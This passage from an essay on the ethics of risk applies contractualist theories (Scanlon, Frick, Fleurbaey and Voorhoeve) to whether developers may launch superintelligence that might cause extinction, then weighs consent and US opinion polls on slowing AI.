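None of these limits explains why anyone may impose the risk at all. One answer comes from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. Each person's objection counts separately, so many small objections cannot add up to outweigh a large one.

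In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick measures a person's objection to a risk by the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. He imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they have one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. If all the children have the second vaccine and the risks are independent, about 1,000 will die.

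Frick thinks the second vaccine is permissible because it is the better choice for every child. Someone choosing for a single child would pick it, and choosing it for a million children is the same decision made a million times. On the rival view, the choice depends on what happens to people afterwards. The children who die under the second vaccine lose their whole lives, while the worst anyone suffers under the first is a limp. On this view, the first vaccine is right because the children who die have the strongest objection.

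Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defended a conclusion of this second kind in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013). Applied to Frick's example, their argument is that a person who knew which 1,000 children would die, and who gave priority to those who would lose most, would choose the first vaccine. The choice would be the same whichever children would die, so there is no need to know who they are before making it.

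This is a strong argument, since Frick himself rejects a vaccine that is sure to fail 1,000 children whose names are known in advance. But the second view seems too strict for ordinary life. Building a long railway is almost certain to kill somebody, and no passenger gains as much from it as that person loses. If only the largest individual loss mattered, hardly anyone could build a railway. Both views permit inoculation, because the children who would die of smallpox without it have as strong an objection to forgoing it as the children who would die from the operation have to performing it.

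The two views differ much less when everyone shares the risk. If superintelligence either kills everyone or gives everyone a longer life, nobody's gains depend on other people's deaths in either outcome. The argument from full information also fails, because a fully informed person would go ahead if the launch were going to succeed and refuse if it were going to fail, so there is no single choice to copy. The objection on behalf of those who lose is therefore stronger against AI accidents that kill only some people than against extinction.

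Conflicts remain between people with different prospects. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would fall to about 6% if everyone waited eleven years. On Bostrom's assumption that success cures ageing, waiting would improve a healthy young woman's chance of a very long life by about 14 percentage points. A man with five years to live would lose an 80% chance of a very long life. Frick's view compares objections one at a time, and the man's is stronger, so the view implies that people should launch now. That is a surprising result from a theory designed to protect individuals, and billions of young people might reasonably object. They could reply that launching might kill them while waiting only fails to save him, but this relies on the distinction between killing and letting die rather than on anyone's prospects.

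Frick's theory does better with the objection that Bostrom's reasoning would allow people to kill most of humanity at random so that the rest could live for centuries. Frick requires a policy to be justifiable at each stage, given what people know by then. Once a lottery has chosen its victims, killing them is no longer in their interest, so the policy fails. A launch doesn't have to include such a stage. But developers learn more as they build and test a system, so a justification that was good when training began might no longer hold on launch day.

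A gamble can be good for everyone without everyone having accepted it, so d'Alembert's objection to forced inoculation still applies. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, as Häggström says. A ban would also affect people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might otherwise have lived, though it would only stop them from taking a gamble that also endangered everyone else. Voting is the usual compromise. When New England towns voted on inoculation, the people most likely to catch smallpox from inoculated patients lived in those towns. Americans are only about 4% of the people an AI catastrophe would threaten, so a vote in Congress is much weaker evidence of consent.

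### What Americans want

AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll by their publication, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

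These answers support moving some of the decision away from companies, but they don't show what chance of catastrophe people would accept. Someone can be very concerned about a 1% risk and still think it worth taking for a cure for cancer. Someone can also want slower progress without supporting a ban.

A 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults came closer to asking about a safety standard. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. "Proven safe" sounds stricter than anything Jones or Bostrom calculated. But people call airliners safe while knowing that they occasionally crash, so respondents who wanted proof of safety were not necessarily demanding zero risk.
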